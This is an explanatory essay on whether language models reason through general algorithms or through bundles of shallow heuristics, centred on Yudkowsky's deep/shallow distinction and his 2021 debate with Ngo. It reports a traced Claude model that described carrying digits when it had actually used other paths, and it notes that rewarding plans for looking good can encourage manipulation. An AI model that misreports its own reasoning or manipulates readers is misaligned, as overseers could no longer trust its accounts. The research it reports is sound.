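# Whether shallow pattern heuristics can combine into general reasoning

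## What is the dispute about?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and the best of them can now do tasks that people do by reasoning, such as proving theorems, writing software and carrying out projects with many steps. The models learned their methods for these tasks through training, first on enormous amounts of text and then on practice problems, rather than having the methods programmed in. Researchers disagree about what those methods are. Some think that a model learns a very large number of shallow patterns, each good for a narrow range of cases, and that chaining enough of them together amounts to general reasoning. Others think that general reasoning needs a deeper structure, which a collection of approximations will lack however large it gets.

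### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives from the previous layer and passes on the results. Adjustable settings, called parameters or weights, determine how much each number counts. A large model has billions of weights, and training means adjusting them.

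Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train the network to predict the next token (a word-sized piece of text) in books, web pages and code. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes training on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. Suppose the text contains the line "36 + 59 = 95". The network receives everything up to and including the equals sign and gives each possible next token a probability. If 95 gets a low probability, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make 95 more probable. The procedure then repeats this for the other tokens in the text.

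Post-training turns this text predictor into something that answers questions. Straight after pretraining, a network may well follow a question with another question, because questions in its training text often come in runs. Part of post-training is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward. The reward can come from human preferences or, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, from checking the answer, which suits mathematics and programming. For the sum above, the model would write several attempts, a program would mark those ending in 95 as correct, and the training procedure would make the model more likely to write text like the correct attempts.

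Neither phase of training requires the network to use a particular method of addition. The training text includes schoolbook explanations of how to add, but a network can learn to reproduce an explanation without using it to add. Training adjusts the weights according to the output, so any internal arrangement that produces 95 is acceptable.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. It produces one token and goes through a fixed number of layers, so a hard question gets no more consecutive steps than an easy one. Models can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, because each new token joins the input for the next forward pass. A model that writes "6 plus 9 is 15, carry 1" can use the carry later instead of producing the whole sum at once. This kind of text, written before the answer, is called a chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI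 Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), chains of thought started in 2022 as a trick for users, who got better answers when they told a model to think step by step. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers trained models to do this unprompted.

### Three ways to add

The crudest way to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99 is to look up the answer in a table with an entry for each of the 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs, such as 36 + 59 = 95. Every answer in the table is correct, but it has no entry for 100 + 1. Each extra digit makes the table a hundred times larger, so covering three-digit numbers takes a million entries.

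Column addition, the method children learn at school, needs far less. Each of its facts takes two digits, with or without a carry from the column to the right, and gives the digit to write down and the carry to pass on, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 facts. For 36 + 59, the right-hand column has 6 and 9 with no carry, which gives 5 and a carry of 1. The next column has 3 and 5 with a carry, which gives 9. The same 200 facts work for numbers of any length because the method reuses them in every column. Column addition is therefore a general algorithm, meaning a finite procedure that gives the right answer for every case of a problem, whatever its size.

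A less familiar way to add two numbers combines two rules that are each too weak alone. One estimates the sum to within two per cent, which puts 36 + 59 between 93 and 97. The other gives only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 ends in 5. The estimate leaves several possible sums and the last digit leaves about twenty, but only 95 satisfies both. Each rule is a heuristic, a simple rule that gives right or nearly right answers on a limited range of cases. Together they are exact for every pair of two-digit numbers, because the largest possible sum is 198 and two per cent of that is just under 4, too little to leave two candidates with the same last digit. For a sum near 10,000, the same precision leaves a range about 400 wide, in which about forty numbers end in the right digit.

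The dispute is hard to settle because the general algorithm also uses a table. A schoolchild memorizes that 6 and 9 make 15, just as the full table stores its 10,000 entries. Column addition is general because it applies the same memorized facts in every column. Finding small lookup tables in a network therefore doesn't show whether it adds by a general algorithm; one would also have to find out how the network uses them. Perfect test performance doesn't settle the question either, since two heuristics, the estimate and the last-digit rule, can together give the right answer across the whole range tested.

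### Generalisation

Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. Suppose a learner has seen 9,000 of the 10,000 two-digit sums and is tested on the remaining 1,000. If it has only memorised the sums it saw, it fails on every new one. If it has learned column addition, it gets them all right, and so does a learner that uses the estimate and the last-digit rule. The test therefore detects pure memorisation but can't show which of the other two methods a learner is using.

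To separate the other two methods, a tester has to use cases that differ in kind from the training data (out-of-distribution cases), such as longer numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested language models released in 2024 and 2025 on adding pairs of random numbers, with a hundred pairs for every length from 1 to 100 digits. The models were told to write just the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100 per cent for every model except one that could run a program to do the sum. The number of long sums in the models' training data is unknown, so the longer cases may not have been wholly out of distribution.

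The mistakes make it less clear whether this is a method reaching the limit of its range, as it appears to be. Of the errors that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made, 92.4 per cent were of two kinds that a person doing column addition might also make: misaligning the digits, or getting a carry wrong where a column came to exactly 9 or 10. The carrying errors also looked largely like independent slips. A random 100-digit sum has about nineteen columns that come to 9 or 10, so a person who understood column addition perfectly but slipped at one in fifty of those columns would get about a third of these sums wrong. A model can fail on long cases because it lacks the algorithm or because it executes the algorithm carelessly, and its accuracy score alone is not enough to tell which.

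### The two positions

Addition is one narrow skill, but the dispute is about general reasoning, which has no widely accepted definition. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), an essay on what language models can and cannot do, offers a workable one: the ability to think carefully and precisely, step by step, and the ability to apply such thinking in novel situations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence whose distinction between deep and shallow later gave the debate its vocabulary, made an early case for deep structure in *Artificial Addition* (2007), a parable about a world in which nobody understands how addition works. Experts there build calculators by typing in sums of numbers up to one hundred, and the machines return an error for two hundred plus two hundred. Some people propose entering more facts. Others want a machine that learns the network of relations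 between numbers, or one that reads about them on the web. Yudkowsky argues that all of them are working around an insight they lack, and that anyone who had it would need almost none of the stored facts. Critics of today's systems argue similarly. François Chollet, who created the ARC visual puzzles as a test of reasoning on new problems, argued in 2024 that language models only appear to reason, because they have seen so many problems to match against. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. If that is right, more training data widens the range of problems a model can solve, but the model will have the same trouble with problems outside that range.

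Those who think patterns can suffice reply that the parable has aged badly. *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023) points out that developers went on to build working language models by having them learn a vast network of relations from text on the internet, an approach Yudkowsky had listed among the confused proposals. The essay argues that learning language and induction (inferring a rule from instances) would be an odd way to build a calculator because neither is part of arithmetic, but that both are parts of intelligence, and people have put most of what they know into words, including the rules of good reasoning. It grants that a simple core of intelligence may still exist. Defenders of this side can also point to the 200 digit facts, which are individually shallow but make up a general algorithm once something applies them in order. They can question how general human reasoning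 is, too, since few people could play seven-dimensional noughts and crosses in their heads, an example from *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*. The same essay recalls that as late as 2020 some in the field argued that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals".

Everyone in the debate accepts that the models get real results. Kambhampati spoke of "wondrous times" after an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in May 2026. The two positions also do not correspond exactly to enthusiasm and scepticism about language models. Someone can believe that general reasoning needs deep structure and that training has already given the models that structure. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model that solved the problem reasons as a human would. He could accept everything in Yudkowsky's parable and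 still expect the models to keep improving.

### Four questions that run together

People in this dispute often talk past each other because they treat several questions as one. One is the mathematical question of whether simple pieces can in principle do everything that general reasoning requires. The answer depends on how the pieces combine. For example, the rules for adding single digits are enough to add numbers of any length if they can be applied repeatedly, column by column. A single forward pass has a fixed number of layers in which to do this, while a chain of thought can get longer as the numbers do. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* makes this distinction, citing a theoretical result that the transformer, the usual design for language models, can reason generally when it generates text step by step. It also notes that training on next-token prediction won't necessarily teach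 a transformer to do so.

What mechanisms training actually produces is an empirical question about particular networks, and knowing whether heuristics could in principle combine into general reasoning would not answer it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether four language models did short sums by a robust algorithm or from memorised examples. They concluded that the models did neither and relied on a "bag of heuristics". This finding covers only arithmetic in those four models, and a network might well contain something else for another task or after different training.

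It is also unclear how to tell whether a model reasons generally. Right answers are weak evidence, as the two-digit sums illustrate, and a model's own account of its method may be no better. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's researchers traced one of its Claude models as it added 36 and 59. The model used one path for the rough size of the sum and another for the last digit, but when asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1. Chains of thought raise a similar doubt. Kambhampati's laboratory reported in 2025 that replacing a model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not lower its performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers can still alter the problems or look inside the network, but either way they need a criterion for when a collection of rules counts as one algorithm, and they have not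 agreed on one.

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* argues that if language models cannot reason generally, and neither greater size nor added tools make up for it, then dangerous AI is at least one breakthrough away. A system that cannot schedule a meeting with several copies of itself, for example, is unlikely to lead a coup. Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, wants models to be right for the right reasons, so that people can trust them in fields where answers cannot be checked quickly. A system built from heuristics may fail when conditions change, while one with a general algorithm may keep working, which is also dangerous if it is working towards something that nobody intended.

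## What does Yudkowsky mean by deep and shallow knowledge?

By 2008 Yudkowsky was calling some reasoning "deep" and other reasoning "surface", but he has rarely defined either word. In 2021 Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, reread years of his essays to work out what he meant, and sent him a draft. Yudkowsky commented that he had been using "deep patterns" for two different things. One, which Shimi called deep knowledge, is a person's compressed causal understanding of a subject, which rules out whole classes of hypotheses. The other, deep cognition, is the widely reusable problem-solving patterns that Yudkowsky expects inside a general intelligence.

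The argument over language models is about deep cognition, because it concerns how they work internally, but Shimi explained only deep knowledge. He thought deep knowledge and deep cognition were linked but did not understand the link well enough to write about it. Deep knowledge is also much better documented.

### Extending a trend past its causes

Yudkowsky's clearest explanation comes from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how fast AI would progress once machines could do AI research themselves. Hanson used the historical record, in which growth has gone through a few long exponential phases, to infer what the next phase might look like. Yudkowsky objected that this was surface reasoning, and Hanson asked him what that meant.

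Yudkowsky answered with Moore's law, which says that computing power doubles every eighteen months or so. Some futurists extended the curve decades ahead, past the point where machines would be far more intelligent than people. But human engineers design the chips, and the doubling time presumably depends in part on how fast they think. If minds running a million times faster took over the work and the old curve still held, chips would be about a hundred times faster after ten years, though the new designers would have had ten million years' worth of thinking. Yudkowsky found that absurd and was confident that progress would speed up, but he would not say by how much. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, from the same debate, he also called the law a red herring for predicting when AI would arrive.

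Yudkowsky generally objected to assuming that a pattern in a process's outputs will continue after the process changes, without describing the process itself. Shimi illustrates this with a restaurant. Someone has eaten a wonderful dish there twenty times and expects it to be good next time. Then the cook leaves, or the kitchen changes its supplier. To work out whether either change matters, the diner needs to know what makes the dish good, such as its seasoning.

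Yudkowsky did not object to extending Moore's law from 2008 to 2015, when the engineers would still be human. Whether something is surface or deep, he wrote, depends on "what kind of context shifts you try to extrapolate past". The same knowledge can therefore be deep enough for one change and too shallow for another. Column addition, for example, still works on longer numbers, where the estimate and the last-digit rule fail. But it fails in base eight, where 6 + 3 makes 11, because many of the memorised digit facts are wrong there. A person who knows why one carries can work out the new facts and continue. Calling a model's knowledge shallow is therefore not very informative without naming the change that makes it fail, and this also makes a technical criterion harder to find.

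Yudkowsky thought past trends were sometimes a better guide than theory. He accepted that people who plan a project in detail tend to be too optimistic. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they estimate how long it will take this year. Psychologists call comparing with past cases in this way the outside view. Yudkowsky thought it failed for events without close precedents, where the causes themselves change. He thought the best one could do for such events was to reason about the causes and accept loose conclusions, on the few questions where the support heavily favors one answer.

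Such reasoning can go wrong if the causal model leaves something out. One reader pointed out in 2008 that chip designers already relied more on computers with each generation. This extra machine intelligence had only kept the doubling time steady, because the problems kept getting harder. The reader added that nobody had thought of this in advance, and that people who bet against the graph had generally lost. Yudkowsky answered that he knew no systematic way to resolve the disagreement. Growing difficulty could offset part of any speed-up in thinking, and we can't tell how much from a model that includes only the engineers.

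*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) draws on an argument that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976 about the Phillips curve, a trade-off in which unemployment falls as inflation rises. Economists had observed this trade-off while the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to restrain inflation. When the Federal Reserve let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect rising prices, and the curve shifted. Workers who expect prices to rise by 6 per cent, for example, ask for wages that rise as fast, so employers no longer gain by hiring more of them. Lucas concluded that inflation and unemployment were not deep enough concepts to give a stable relationship when policy changed. Yudkowsky wanted concepts that would stay stable while minds changed in speed, size and software quality. But he acknowledged that the outside view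 teaches people to distrust abstractions that nobody can measure.

### Ruling things out

Deep knowledge is mostly useful for ruling out what cannot work. Yudkowsky usually compares it to the case against perpetual motion. A physicist who knows that energy is conserved can reject a perpetual motion machine without finding the faulty part. An inventor who responds by adding another wheel has not explained how the machine could avoid conserving energy. Shimi thinks Yudkowsky dismisses so many proposals for making AI safe on the same grounds, because they do not address his reason for expecting the whole class to fail. Ruling out hypotheses can also support a positive conclusion if only one remains.

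Yudkowsky does not claim that his views are as certain as physics. In 2021 he told Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, that if the question were one of thermodynamics, they would not be debating it, because he would simply say that nobody can build the machine in question.

In *Truly Part Of You*, Yudkowsky suggests testing for this kind of understanding by imagining that a piece of knowledge vanished from your mind and asking whether you could regenerate it. A person who can count could work out again in seconds that seven plus six is thirteen, but a program that stores the fact as a record would need someone to type it in again. The test gets harder as more knowledge is lost. Yudkowsky thought he could prove Pythagoras' theorem again if he lost every proof of it. He was less sure that he would notice the theorem if he lost that too, and he left open whether he could reinvent the idea of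 mathematical proof.

The same essay describes a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket for each sheep that leaves the fold and takes one out for each that returns. An apprentice who understands that the pebbles stand for sheep takes out an extra pebble dropped in by accident, but one who has only memorised the routine doesn't know what to do.

Shimi reads the test as a search for compression. If a few principles can regenerate most of what a person knows about a subject, that is unlikely to be luck. However, a reader of the essay noticed that someone who memorises as little as possible and derives the rest may never recover a memorised piece they lose, because the remaining pieces may not be enough to derive it. The most basic principles would therefore fail the test, which works best on what follows from them.

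### Einstein in his armchair

Yudkowsky's favourite historical example is Albert Einstein. According to *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Einstein found general relativity, his theory of gravity, with almost no experimental data. He began from convictions about what a physical law should look like. He thought nobody in a closed room should be able to tell whether the room was accelerating one way or the rest of the universe the other way. The new law also had to conserve energy and momentum, and to explain why an object's weight always matches its inertia. He wrote down the simplest theory with these properties, and it accounted for a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Shimi at first took relativity to be the deep knowledge here, but later decided that Yudkowsky meant the constraints that had led Einstein to it.

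Yudkowsky uses probability to argue that luck can't explain such a feat. Suppose there are a million equally probable candidate laws. Raising one of them to a probability of 10 per cent takes evidence that favours it by a factor of about 111,000. Getting from 10 to 80 per cent takes only a further factor of 36. Most of the evidence is therefore needed before the right law even looks worth testing, so a scientist with good reason to propose it must already have that evidence. Someone could guess one law correctly without evidence, but Einstein was right several times in a row.

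Observations of Mercury helped Einstein arrive at general relativity, though Yudkowsky had treated them as a check on the finished theory. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, pointed out in a comment on *Einstein's Speed* that Einstein took a long detour between 1913 and 1915, when he gave up general covariance, the requirement that the laws take the same form in every system of coordinates, and looked for equations that would work well enough without it. One of the main reasons he came back to it was that his figure for Mercury was too small by a factor of two. The reply was "Correction accepted". According to MathPages' *Conquering the Perihelion*, Einstein published his successful calculation for Mercury on 18 November 1915, shortly before he arrived at the final equations.

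Einstein's constraints cut an enormous number of possible laws down to a few. But a reader of Shimi's essay argued that someone who narrows thousands of theories down to four and then picks one has a three in four chance of being wrong. Choosing among the four takes data, which are plentiful in physics and scarce in the study of future AI. Shimi agreed that Yudkowsky had overstated the case but still thought the narrowing was the important part. Yudkowsky himself had warned that people remember the scientists who found the answer first by armchair reasoning, and that many famous attempts failed.

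### The demand for predictions

Knowledge that mainly rules things out is hard to check, and Yudkowsky's opponents have often challenged him on this. In 2008, Hanson asked what data Yudkowsky had if he couldn't connect his abstractions to the historical record. In 2021, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), asked how Yudkowsky could keep saying that events would surprise people who shared Christiano's views without making some prediction of his own.

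Ngo wanted advance predictions from expected utility theory, on which Yudkowsky bases much of his thinking about intelligence. People easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen, and Ngo considered advance predictions almost the only reliable protection against this. In expected utility theory, an agent considers the possible outcomes of each action, multiplies how much it values each outcome by how likely that outcome is, and chooses the action with the highest total.

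Yudkowsky replied that the theory's predictions rarely look new because people have already made them for shallower reasons. For example, evolutionary psychology predicts that people enjoy sex. Everybody already knew that, but only evolutionary psychology explains why organisms have a passion for sex rather than for rolling down hills. He also thought Ngo was holding the theory they were discussing to the wrong standard. Newton's theory of gravity makes a claim about the world that could be false, whereas probability theory and calculus are valid whatever the world is like. He argued that the right question about ideas like probability theory and calculus is how anyone knows that a particular part of the world comes close to fitting them.

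Ngo answered that physicists know exactly what it means to apply calculus to a planet. Nobody has explained nearly as clearly how expected utility applies to minds in general, so an outsider can't tell whether Yudkowsky has a precise concept or an evocative metaphor. A successful prediction would help to tell which it is. The lack of a clear explanation is a good reason for outsiders to be cautious, but Yudkowsky may still be right.

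In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed that each side in the argument over self-improving AI write down how much additional intelligence it expected from a given investment, and say which possible curves relating the two were ruled out by the historical record. He expected this to yield a few yes-or-no answers, not precise forecasts.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's outlook, offered Ngo's side a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium can often convert one nutrient into another and back, depending on which is scarce. Doing both at once would waste energy, so it should switch one conversion off. Utility theory extends this to any number of reactions. At any moment, we should be able to assign every substance, including the cell's energy supply, a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

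Suppose a cell can use energy to turn A into B, and can also turn B into C and C back into A. If it ran all three reactions, B would have to be worth at least as much as A plus the energy, C at least as much as B, and A at least as much as C. A would then have to be worth more than itself, which is impossible, so the theory predicts that the cell suppresses at least one of the reactions.

Wentworth knew of no measurements either way. If a cell broke the rule, he would expect it to be spending the energy on something useful that biologists did not yet understand. Shimi thought this sounded like a theory that no result could refute, but Wentworth said that finding no such use would count heavily against it. Physicists are similarly justified in looking for a hidden source of energy when an engine seems to beat the theoretical limit. Ngo welcomed the example and thought that collecting more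 like it was among the most promising ways forward. Even if the prediction held, it would be evidence about cells shaped by natural selection, and someone would still have to show that training shapes AI systems in the same way.

### A complaint about Yudkowsky's own arguments

One commenter on Shimi's essay said that Yudkowsky's own arguments often seemed shallow. Yudkowsky had argued that a machine that only produces plans is one line of code away from a dangerous one, so it is liable to be dangerous in many ways itself. The commenter compared this to saying that a loaded gun is one trigger pull away from killing someone, so it is deadly in many ways. A causal model of the gun would instead explain which ways of handling it are deadly and why.

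Another reader replied that a shallow presentation can rest on a deep idea, and filled in some of the causes. People who read a plan and act on it are already carrying it out, so a machine that is good at predicting people can act through them. The commenter was not convinced by this but was persuaded by a different explanation, that developers who reward plans during training for looking good to readers also encourage plans that manipulate those readers. By Yudkowsky's standard, a listener who receives a conclusion without its causes has only shallow knowledge of it, even if the speaker's knowledge is deep.

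### What is known of deep cognition

Yudkowsky has explained much less about deep cognition. His main claim is that the structure that makes a large mind work is far smaller than the mind itself. He told Ngo that the human brain is large but "the coherence in it is simple", and that a very simple pattern can carry over to situations that only weakly resemble the ones that produced it.

Yudkowsky's evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and the same brains went on to build nuclear power plants. Relatively few genetic changes separate people from chimpanzees, so he infers that a small addition to a design can make a mind capable in many fields at once. Christiano objects that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, so their failure to build such things may be weak evidence about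 how abilities grow when engineers aim for usefulness directly.

Yudkowsky contrasts this simple structure with shallow patterns, which are learned regularities that work on cases similar to those in training but don't capture what produces them. He thinks AI systems can memorise such patterns in training much faster than evolution can produce genes. This allowed GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to handle a wide range of written tasks even though he considers it less intelligent and less deeply general than a chimpanzee.

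He admits that he has not managed to convey what the simple structure is. He told Ngo that people might need homework exercises to grasp how one structure appears in many places, and that he had not figured out what the exercises should be. The closest he came was suggesting that people take agents whose choices break the rules of expected utility and work out, a few dozen times, how to pump money out of them. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original fruit, three pennies poorer. Wentworth's bacterium would lose energy in the same way if it ran all three reactions. The exercises would presumably teach people to see similarities like this one.

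One reader took all this to mean "Trust me". If Einstein had announced his conclusions and said that nobody could understand them without exercises he couldn't specify, listeners would have had reason to move only a little towards his view. Shimi believes that Yudkowsky is sincere but relies too heavily on examples, and that most people would learn faster if he stated the idea directly and then gave the examples. Without such a statement, researchers who look inside a trained network have no agreed description of deep cognition to compare with what they find.

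## What did Yudkowsky and Ngo disagree about in 2021?

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky began a series of written debates on Discord, moderated by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. Ngo hoped that AI systems would become excellent researchers, and help make later systems safe, well before they became good at pursuing goals in the world. Yudkowsky expected the two abilities to arrive close together because he thought they depend on the same deep problem-solving patterns. Much of the debate was therefore about how much a system could do without those patterns.

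Yudkowsky asked anyone summarising the debate to report what he said and what he was replying to, rather than announce his main idea. He says different things to different people, depending on where each gets stuck. He also improvised some of his forecasts in answer to Ngo's questions.

### What GPT-3 showed

Ngo suggested that an AI could learn to prove theorems far better than any human without developing real-world goals. He cited GPT-3, which could do a range of reasoning tasks but showed little sign of pursuing goals. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns" and was very unlike a human mind. He suspected that more layers alone would not make a future GPT-6 a general intelligence, because training would not be working on deep enough patterns.

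He also pointed out that nobody could make GPT-3 think harder about a question, whereas the operators of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, could let it search further ahead through possible moves.

Ngo also imagined an AI with a shallow grasp of how to cause things in the world. When Yudkowsky asked what he meant by "shallow", Ngo compared it to GPT-3's grasp of language. Yudkowsky took this to mean that the system would fail on an example mildly outside its training data, and Ngo roughly agreed. As an example, Yudkowsky would have liked to say that GPT-4 might learn to multiply 27 by 18 and still be unable to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. But Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, had already shown that those two skills were close together. The test depends on the tester judging correctly what counts as mildly outside the training data, and Yudkowsky's first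 example was too close to that data.

Ngo expected the limits of training to show up in long tasks. An AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might reason well for that long but lose track of its reasoning over a month, because its training had not taught it long-term memory. Yudkowsky expected learned abilities to carry further. He cited Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens and then handled about 4,000. He would not be surprised by another tenfold increase, while Ngo would be a little surprised.

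In their second conversation, Ngo asked why training should find a strong general mind rather than something else that scores well. Yudkowsky replied that hard problems contain many subproblems. Solving them all with one set of overlapping patterns can be easier than solving each separately, so many kinds of search will find the shared patterns first. Column addition is likewise easier than a full table of sums. He had earlier given the example of driving, where training a system to drive red cars produces one that can also drive blue cars, whether or not the trainer wants that.

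Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-3 had not found the shared patterns because its design could not reach them with the amounts of training then in prospect, though he said he could be wrong. He would not say in public what he thought was missing, because he considered such ideas dangerous to publish, so outsiders can't check his view of what separates GPT-3 from a general intelligence. Ngo offered a reason for the difference that both of them accepted. Human genes hold too little information to pass on what parents know, so each person has to work it out again, which favours general methods of learning. A network can store far more of what it learns directly in its weights.

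GPT-3 had also surprised Yudkowsky, because it had a simpler design than he had expected and generalised more widely. He had argued against Hanson in 2008 that one design could cover many fields, since people design cars without a part of the brain specifically for designing cars. In a later conversation he told Ngo that GPT-3 was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic and had come closest to predicting it. But it did not convince him that the same design with 300 trillion parameters, well over a thousand times as many as GPT-3 had, would match a human.

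Yudkowsky had concentrated on AI that improves itself and had missed the duller possibility that people could get results by using ten thousand chips on a problem. He and Ngo drew different lessons from this surprise. Yudkowsky considered his old argument correct about self-improvement, but something else had happened first. Ngo replied that the old conclusion had depended on the unstated premise that nothing else would make the argument less relevant, and that the argument about deep patterns needed the same premise. Yudkowsky agreed that such premises should be stated. He also thought it reasonable to suspect that another surprising revolution would come before general intelligence, but much more questionable to expect one that brought particular benefits.

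### Theorems, Go and cars

Yudkowsky conceded the most to shallow methods in mathematics. He imagined aliens who would save the world in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture in number theory. Someone could try to build a shallow mind that memorised huge numbers of proof patterns by practising against itself. It would never abstract mathematics as deeply as people do, but a wide memory and a deep search might be enough to find the proof. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his model of intelligence ruled it out.

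Formal proof suits this approach because a program can check every line, so the search can try many bad guesses and discard them. Ngo said he had actually been thinking of a mind that understands mathematics more deeply than people do, and perhaps understands little else. Such a system would be narrow but not shallow in Yudkowsky's sense.

Ngo thought pattern recognition mattered much more in mathematics than in running a company, which takes motivation and long-term memory. Yudkowsky answered that human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He thought an AI mathematician built like GPT-3 would still need an outer program to direct its search, like the one in the game-playing program AlphaZero.

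Yudkowsky thought science was harder to do this way and asked Ngo to guess why. Ngo suggested that people have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a machine can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this mattered and added that scientists have to come up with hypotheses about the real world and may also have to plan experiments to distinguish between them.

In a later conversation with Ngo about these questions, Yudkowsky observed that people learn which tasks are shallow partly by being surprised. Many had expected Go to need deeper thought than chess. He believed that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players, thought more deeply than Deep Blue, the chess computer of the 1990s, but much less deeply than the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had thought necessary. Driving had looked ideal for machine learning until the last 0.1 per cent of road conditions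 proved difficult. In 2014, someone predicting the next big surprise could easily have named cars rather than Go.

Ngo replied that a simple rule would have got this right, since Go resembles chess and chess had fallen to shallow methods, though he admitted he was saying so in hindsight. Yudkowsky objected that the chess techniques had already failed at Go, while driving had recently made sudden progress. Ngo then predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". Yudkowsky said he had the same sense, and that he thought mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go. Ngo expected mathematics to need new techniques too, but a smaller change than the one from chess to Go, and remarked that they weren't finding a strong disagreement. AI models have since solved open problems in mathematics, but that alone doesn't show whether they did it shallowly.

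### GPT-3 against a person

Ngo tried to find a disagreement by comparing AI with the least able people. He expected AI to do research better than a "village idiot" before it became generally intelligent. Yudkowsky expected such narrow AI to stay below the best human scientists. But all humans have very similar brains, so it would be odd if the limits of shallow learning fell exactly in the gap between the village idiot and Einstein. Yudkowsky said he had not thought much about the question but suspected the limits lay below the village idiot's level. Ngo called this a strong prediction.

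To make the disagreement more concrete, they compared GPT-3 with a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Ngo thought GPT-3 was far behind this person in common sense but was less sure about abstract science, where it at least recognised the terms. Yudkowsky thought the person was far ahead. He argued that if this person were paid to spend a year working with an editor, they could learn to write better nonsense about economics than GPT-3, still without understanding economics. GPT-3 had been trained on more text than the person had read, but he thought its breadth did not add up to anything because it lacked even this person's depth.

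Ngo proposed an experiment in which a person would study an economics textbook for a month and then answer questions such as whether printing money raises inflation. Yudkowsky would not estimate how many people could beat GPT-3. He objected that GPT-3 had not learned its answers from textbooks, and that a fair contest would have the person read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation and then write more of them. He preferred to test multiplication. He thought many participants could learn to multiply six-digit numbers if somebody paid them well, and would then beat GPT-3 easily.

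Ngo then imagined a later model that could hold a reasonable position in a debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be new. He argued that if it had found them on the internet, it would need only a good memory and some talent for paraphrase, neither of which would help it do science. Ngo thought requiring points no professor had made was a very high standard, since most professors might not meet it. Well-reviewed papers by the model would not convince Yudkowsky either, because he thinks many published papers only rearrange scientific-sounding sentences. He recalled that a program by three MIT students had already produced nonsense papers that fooled journals.

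Ngo found this reasonable but noted that it made tests harder to design. Yudkowsky could attribute any fluent performance to breadth, so they did not agree on an experiment. He would have accepted original, correct work as evidence, but such work takes much longer to confirm in economics than in mathematics.

### Steam engines and nanotechnology

Ngo held that heuristics and instincts specific to one field "get you a long way". He argued that evolution could produce a better footballer than John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of his century, by adding features useful only for football. Yudkowsky doubted that a similar approach would work for inventing nanotechnology, by which he meant molecular machines of the kind the engineer Eric Drexler described in *Nanosystems*. He didn't expect people to find a way to invent it using only shallow thinking before they built an AI capable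 of deep thought.

Ngo asked which steps of thought the invention would take. Yudkowsky chose an answer that he hoped was too vague to help AI developers:

- thinking outside the box, and throwing away generalisations that had governed one's earlier answers and even one's earlier questions
- inventing new ways to represent the questions
- working out which questions to ask, and planning how to answer them
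- doing all this in unfamiliar fields, where simulating a billion training examples would cost too much

Only the last item does much to explain why shallow learning would fail. A system that learns patterns needs examples to learn from, and nobody has a billion examples of successful nanotechnology.

Ngo compared developing nanotechnology to building a car. Thousands of parts each do a specific thing, and although deep principles govern engines, he thought people had hardly needed them to build early ones. Yudkowsky said this was historically false, because steam engines did not work until engineers had the mathematics of heat. Ngo accepted the correction, but his original claim was closer to the truth. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the theory of heat engines in 1824. The next big improvement came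 when James Watt measured how much steam Newcomen's engine wasted and designed a far more efficient one. The steam engine therefore suggests that tinkering can produce a crude machine and that a good one takes more understanding, though there may be no crude version of nanotechnology for tinkerers to find.

They agreed more about AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Ngo suggested that it did only a very small part of the work because it could not generate new abstract concepts. Yudkowsky added that it could not have used such concepts if it had them. Ngo found this fairly persuasive but expected people to get steadily more out of narrow systems. If one system lacked simulations to learn from, for instance, they might train another to help supply them. Yudkowsky replied that if there are too few samples to train the first system, there are also too few to train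 one that generates samples. His objection is a good one where the data can only come from experiments. But in Go or formal proof, a program can produce unlimited practice from the rules alone, which may be why both men thought shallow methods could work in those fields.

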